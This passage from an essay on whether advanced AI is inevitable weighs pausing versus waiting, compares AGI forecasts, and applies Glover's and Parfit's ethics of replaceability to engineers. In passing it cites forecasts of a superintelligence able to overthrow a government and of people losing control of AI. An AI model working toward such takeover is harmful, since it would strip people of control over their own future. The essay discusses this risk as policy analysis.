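Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. We can work out roughly what this is worth. Take the action with a 60 per cent chance of helping, which had an expected gain of −10. Suppose a study could tell you beforehand whether it would help or harm. Six times in ten, the study would tell you to go ahead, and you would gain 150. Otherwise, you would do nothing and lose nothing. Your expected gain would be

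0.6 × 150 = 90

so the study is worth paying up to 90 for. Even a study that gave the wrong answer one time in five would be worth 52. An action that looks like a bad bet today may therefore be an excellent thing to investigate. Greaves and colleagues make a similar suggestion for people who don't yet know how to improve the far future, which is to pay for research into the long-run effects of different projects.

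But the study is useful only if you can still act when it is finished. If *D* has halved by then, the expected gain from waiting falls from 90 to 30. If *D* has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the gain is zero.

This is why some people want to protect the ability to slow AI down later, whatever they think about slowing it now. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. The companies then could not slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong, because a rival would have the same system.

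A pause is easier to reverse than the release of a model that anyone can copy, but during a pause people who are ill now may die before a cure arrives, and a rival may take the lead. The timing of a pause may also matter. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosts a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, one of the three people who wrote that the future of AI is already written. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. One worry in the discussion is that if a pause came now, people "still won't understand what's at stake". If a government can persuade its voters to accept only one long pause, it should save that pause for when they would learn the most from it.

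Gathering information also requires someone to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement. More access might not settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

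### How far apart the forecasts are

How long anyone can afford to wait depends partly on when powerful AI will arrive. In late 2026, well-informed people still disagree about this by more than a decade:

| Who | What they expect | When, or how likely |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028, provisionally |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | AGI | Within two to three years |
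| The AI Futures Project | AI that could replace a company's human researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg's estimate comes from a Digg report of 25 November, and Hassabis's from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Some of the spread is due to definitions. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do the mental tasks that people typically can, which is much less than automating the whole economy. But forecasters also disagree about the same event. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent,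 while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can improve itself without many more chips. If better AI keeps finding ways to get more out of the same computers, each improvement could speed up the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research very soon, and thinks most of AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear quickly.

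Earlier in 2026, Patel, who hosted the discussion, would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind that year, in large part because of progress in mathematics, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). In 2024, models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is little evidence that these systems can ask deep new questions. Patel replies that they solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company is happy with any method that makes its models better.

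He also cites METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that it guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

METR's report shocked Lifland and colleagues, who work with Kokotajlo. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4 per cent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding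 up progress as much as METR's report implied. Three months later, all of them expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that the public, AI experts and even people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting had mostly expected slower progress. Company leaders expected slightly more progress than occurred. This is some reason to take forecasts of early dates more seriously, though people sometimes overcorrect after a mistake.

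### What a date tells us about the destination

The gap between the 2027 and 2040 forecasts is evidence that people don't understand AI progress very well, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI has more than one possible endpoint. Passengers on a train can disagree about when it will arrive simply because some of them don't know the timetable, even if there is only one track.

Agreement on a date wouldn't settle whether people can shape the outcome either. Erdil expects full automation relatively late but has argued that it will come whatever people choose. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year but thinks the result depends on a choice, since people will probably lose control unless they substantially slow the companies down. Yet both agree that civilisation needs a sensible plan on either forecast, and that it should stop antagonising China if it may need a global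 treaty. Erdil's support for planning makes sense if people can still influence the consequences of automation they can't prevent.

Some of the forecasts assume that people can change the date. Lifland and colleagues predict 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so their date describes what will happen if nobody intervenes and doesn't prove that superintelligence is inevitable. They go on to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

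The expected date of an intelligence explosion matters for deciding when to act. The action with a 75 per cent chance of helping has an expected gain of 50 if you act now. Suppose that in two years you could find out whether it would help, but that an intelligence explosion before then would end your chance to influence anything. If you were sure to keep that chance, waiting would be worth 0.75 × 150, or 112.5, because you would act only if the action would help. With a 20 per cent chance of an explosion, which is about Erdil's figure, waiting is worth 90, so it is better than acting now. With a 60 per cent chance, waiting is worth only 45, so acting now is better. Two people who agree about how open the outcome is and how likely the action is to help could therefore still disagree about whether to act now.

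## If someone else would do it anyway, does it matter whether I do?

Barnett and colleagues invite software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", but those engineers could turn the job down. They say the "only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation ourselves or wait for others to start it. This might persuade even an engineer with doubts about automation, who could reason that if it is coming anyway, she may as well take the salary.

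That conclusion doesn't follow. If automation will come whether or not she takes the job, she can't stop it by refusing, but she also doesn't have to accept for it to happen. Its inevitability is no more a reason to take the job than to become a gardener. It also gives her no reason to hurry, just as a tenant who knows her rent will go up one day has no reason to ask for the increase now.

Barnett and colleagues concede that someone who accepts that full automation is inevitable might still want to delay it, to keep human labour relevant for longer. They answer with a separate argument that automation is desirable. They hope it might bring medical cures, an end to chronic pain and more control over our emotions. The invitation depends entirely on this argument, because people have a reason to hasten automation if it would be good and to delay it if it would be bad, whether or not it is inevitable.

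The engineer still has to work out what her own choice would do. It might change whether automation comes, or only when and how. Even if it changed nothing, she might be responsible for harm that somebody else would otherwise have caused.

### What would have happened without you

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody else would always be willing to do it. Yet he thinks it is very hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to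 refute it.

Glover doesn't think the common reply, "What if everyone did that?", helps. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that asking this changes the answer only when we describe the act too crudely. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if scientists took such jobs only when someone equally good would otherwise have taken them, there would be no more weapons than before. Ignoring what others will do can also be dangerous. A country that disarmed because universal disarmament would be best might find that it had disarmed alone.

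In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) also thinks that we should compare what happens if we act with what would happen if we didn't. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. Somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't, but nobody else can save the arm. You should save the arm, although a life matters more. In another case, the weight of four people on a platform is enough to lift a hundred miners out of a flooding shaft. If five people turn up and one of them could save ten people somewhere else, she should go, because the other four will lift the miners without her. Crediting each of the five with saving twenty lives would wrongly imply that she should stay.

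This reasoning may relieve the engineer of some blame, but it also takes away her credit. If the company would otherwise hire someone just as good, her joining won't make cures arrive any sooner, and she might do more good elsewhere. So a company that tells engineers they can hasten automation has to assume that they aren't fully replaceable.

Most people who work on a technology have little effect on when it arrives. Suppose that 1,000 engineers would take ten years to automate the economy, and that the work speeds up in proportion to their number and skill. One engineer who stays for the whole ten years brings automation forward by about three and a half days if nobody would have replaced her. If her replacement would have been 90 per cent as good, the difference is about nine hours.

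About 60 million people die each year, so if automation led to cures that prevented one death in ten, having them nine hours sooner would save about 6,000 lives. But if each extra year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by one percentage point, losing nine hours of preparation would mean about 80,000 more deaths in expectation. These figures are invented, and if chips are scarce an extra engineer may make much less difference. Still, even if someone else would do the work anyway, one person's decision to do it can have a large effect through timing. Whether that effect is good depends on whether the benefits of earlier automation outweigh the risks, a question that inevitability was supposed to make unnecessary.

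The engineer can also affect how the work goes and what other work gets done. Glover notes that the other applicants for the weapons job probably don't choose their work for its usefulness to society. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for a project he knows to be useful, while a rival who loses the job to him may not. It could also be better for a reluctant scientist to take the job and work as slowly as he can without getting sacked. Glover doubts that many people could keep this up, because constant deceit in one part of life tends to spread to the rest.

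### Effects too small to notice

Nobody would notice automation arriving nine hours early, but Glover argues that effects too small to notice can still count. In his story, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so this time each bandit takes just one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, even though the hundred villagers have again lost their whole lunch.

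Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count each contribution as a fraction of the total, not as zero. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover's essay, puts the share of each bandit in Glover's example at a hundred beans, or one lunch, which is exactly what he stole the week before.

In Parfit's version, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but by the end the victims are in agony. Parfit infers that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice, since it is hard to see how a thousand presses could make the pain worse if no single press did. He adds that anyone who still thinks pain can't get worse unless the person in pain notices should condemn the torturers for what they do together.

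Other effects are all or nothing. One vote either decides an election or changes nothing about who wins, and Glover thought the chance of deciding one was so small that the case for voting had to lie elsewhere. Parfit disagreed. He cites an estimate that a vote in a large, closely fought American state had about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate would benefit them by an average of *B* each, the expected benefit of a vote is

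(200,000,000 × *B*) / 100,000,000 = 2*B*

An altruist should therefore vote if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. An engineer whose resignation has only a tiny chance of changing a company's plans could reason the same way if those plans affect everyone.

None of this answers the scientist's excuse when someone else really would do the same work. If a hundred and first bandit is waiting outside the village, ready to replace anyone who stays at home, then a bandit who stays at home saves no beans.

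### Responsibility for what others would have done

If the bandit goes on the raid anyway, most people would still blame him and expect him to give the beans back, but explaining why is surprisingly hard. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that two men shoot him at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Each man can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He defines the guilty group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that restriction, the group could include Fred Astaire, because Parfit would also have survived if both gunmen and Astaire had acted differently.

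Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does and should look instead at what each person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was ending a life, which is enough to make his act wrong in the ordinary sense. People who know that others will probably cause the same harm should still hold back if they lose nothing by it and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too. Holding back can't make things worse and might make them better. But if it involves a sacrifice, as when an engineer gives up a good salary, she has to weigh that sacrifice against the chance that enough others will hold back.

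This leaves the case in which each gunman is certain the other will fire. Parfit thinks they may still deserve blame, depending on their motives. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later reply, goes further, arguing that intentions determine whether such acts are wrong at all and affect whether someone owes compensation. On that view, an engineer who wants people to lose their livelihoods is in a different moral position from one who is trying to cure her sister's illness, even if they write the same code.

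Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the consequences. Glover calls their rule the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a remark in the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that we can avoid doing wrong ourselves. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers about to shoot twenty captives offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller will shoot one. A traveller who refuses in order to protect his integrity reminds Glover of the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion, but it breaks when she kicks away the other sinners clinging to her.

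But the traveller isn't replaceable, because nobody else can save the nineteen. If the weapons scientist is replaceable, nobody else is worse off when he refuses. So his replaceability, which he uses to excuse taking the job, also answers the main objection to turning it down. He may still need the money, and Glover imagines a scientist with a large family and little chance of other work. Financial need is a much better excuse than inevitability, but few software engineers are likely to be in that position.

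### When people believe that refusing is futile

Suppose a hundred scientists are qualified for the weapons job. All of them would rather refuse, but each would accept, believing that somebody else would otherwise take it. Each is right about the others, but only because the others reason the same way. If they all stopped believing that refusal was futile, they would all refuse and the job would go unfilled.

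A great deal can depend on one person, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with a similar example about riots. Suppose one scientist will refuse whatever the others do, a second will refuse if at least one other person has, a third if at least two have, and so on up to the hundredth. The first refusal leads to the second, and eventually all hundred refuse. But if someone convinces the first scientist that refusing is pointless unless somebody else goes first, nobody refuses. The other ninety-nine have the same attitudes as before, but an observer might conclude that the weapons had always been inevitable.

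Glover calls such processes spirals. When people lose confidence in a currency, they stop buying it, which lowers confidence further. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, and so attracts more voters. It is hard to know where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so it is hard to be sure that one refusal makes no difference. Refusals can have wider effects too. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

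This works only if people would hold back when enough others did. If ten of the hundred scientists enjoy the work and would do it regardless, the rest can slow the programme by refusing, but they can't end it. Competition makes matters worse, because a company may gain most from going ahead just when its rivals have stopped. Barnett and colleagues can therefore accept that some predictions come true because people believe them, and still think that theirs would come true even if nobody believed it.

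The belief that AI is bound to transform society can also speed up its development without making anyone give up. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher (2025) argues that people who hold this belief come under pressure to develop transformative AI first. A government that expected AI to be no more important than the fax machine would have little reason to race.

The belief has reached legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, where people from the industry often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," which the paper attributes to a belief in technological inevitability. He may just have been making a political forecast, which a senator is well placed to do, but telling the public that a pause won't happen also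 makes one a little less likely.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, accuses people who build AI of profiting from talk of its inevitability. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" and argues that executives who say AGI is coming whether we like it or not make their own decisions about what to fund and build look like a force of nature. A forecast of five to twenty years suits them, he says, because it is close enough to justify enormous investment and distant enough to put off accountability.

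O'Sullivan also describes how the prediction could fulfil itself. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own firms. Other kinds of AI, such as systems designed to explain their decisions, lose funding and researchers. On his account, the forecast then comes true because it attracted money and people, not because it was a good forecast. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives write, similarly finds that they present AI as the natural result of thousands of years of progress, and argues that this helps to justify huge investment.

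A claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it, as when an umbrella seller predicts rain. Money and belief also can't make every technology succeed. In the 1960s, the British and French governments spent heavily on Concorde because they expected supersonic travel to be the future, but the manufacturers built only 20. Another of O'Sullivan's complaints is that since the middle of the last century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That argument is weaker now that AI has progressed faster than most people forecast. In 2026, the heads of several leading companies supported slowing down, which would be odd if they only wanted speed to look unavoidable. O'Sullivan could reply that they still expect to be in charge, since he thinks their warnings also help present them as humanity's indispensable guardians.

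Dafoe had responded to this kind of criticism before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, extracts from his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes the complaint that talking about AGI as inevitable "deprives citizens of agency". He replies that people who want to shape history shouldn't have "a naive model of what's possible". The rest of society may partly offset, cancel or even reverse their efforts, and sometimes it amplifies them. After the devastation of the Second World War, for example, the German and Japanese economies returned to their earlier growth path within a decade. Dafoe wants people to put their effort where it will last. If one company stopped developing AI on its own, its customers and engineers might simply move to a rival, so a campaigner might do better to work for a rule that covers every company.

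Dafoe is right that false hope wastes effort. He works for Google DeepMind, so O'Sullivan might suspect his motives, but that wouldn't make him wrong. His reply is weaker when the truth of a prediction depends on who believes it. Suppose each scientist in a group would refuse if they expected the others to. Then either "everyone will refuse" or "nobody will refuse" could come true. An accurate adviser would tell the scientists that they will probably refuse if they expect one another to, instead of predicting either outcome, and would then help them find out whether they can expect that.

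Critics of the industry can discourage people as well. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), people consider a narrower range of policies when stories present AI's path as predetermined, and some critical scholars have come to see reform as futile. If these scholars persuade their readers that the companies have already won, they help the companies.

### Is there evidence that the belief changes behaviour?

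There is very little direct evidence on whether arguments that advanced AI is inevitable change people's willingness to act. An experiment could test this by giving some people such an argument and others a different text, then comparing how willing they were to act. Searches found no such experiment, though one may exist. The Senate hearings and the studies of executives' language show that people talk about inevitability, but not how much difference the talk makes.

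Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) came close to a suitable design. They ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They measured what people knew and believed about AI and automation, which policies they wanted, and whether they signed online petitions. Many were pessimistic about what AI would do to jobs, yet demand for government action was substantial. So expecting harm doesn't necessarily make people passive. But people can expect harm without thinking it inevitable, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish these beliefs.

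Signing a petition would be a good measure for a direct test, because it is a real act, though a small one. If researchers split the same number of people into two equal groups, and talk of inevitability lowered the share who signed from 20 to 18 per cent, they would have about a three in four chance of detecting the difference.

In an experiment reported in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, researchers told 482 of 993 respondents about the risk that unrestricted use of AI tools erodes skill with numbers. Before this, both groups had thought on average that the tools improved such skills. Afterwards, the informed group thought that the tools did harm in the long run, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations. Yet demand for the tools barely differed between the groups, and the difference was well within what chance would produce (*P* = 0.747).

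The same information did increase support for restrictions that would apply to everyone. The researchers didn't ask whether people thought AI was inevitable, and there could be other explanations, such as parents valuing the tools for something besides arithmetic. But parents would behave this way if they wanted everyone to hold back and thought that holding back only their own child was useless, or even harmful.
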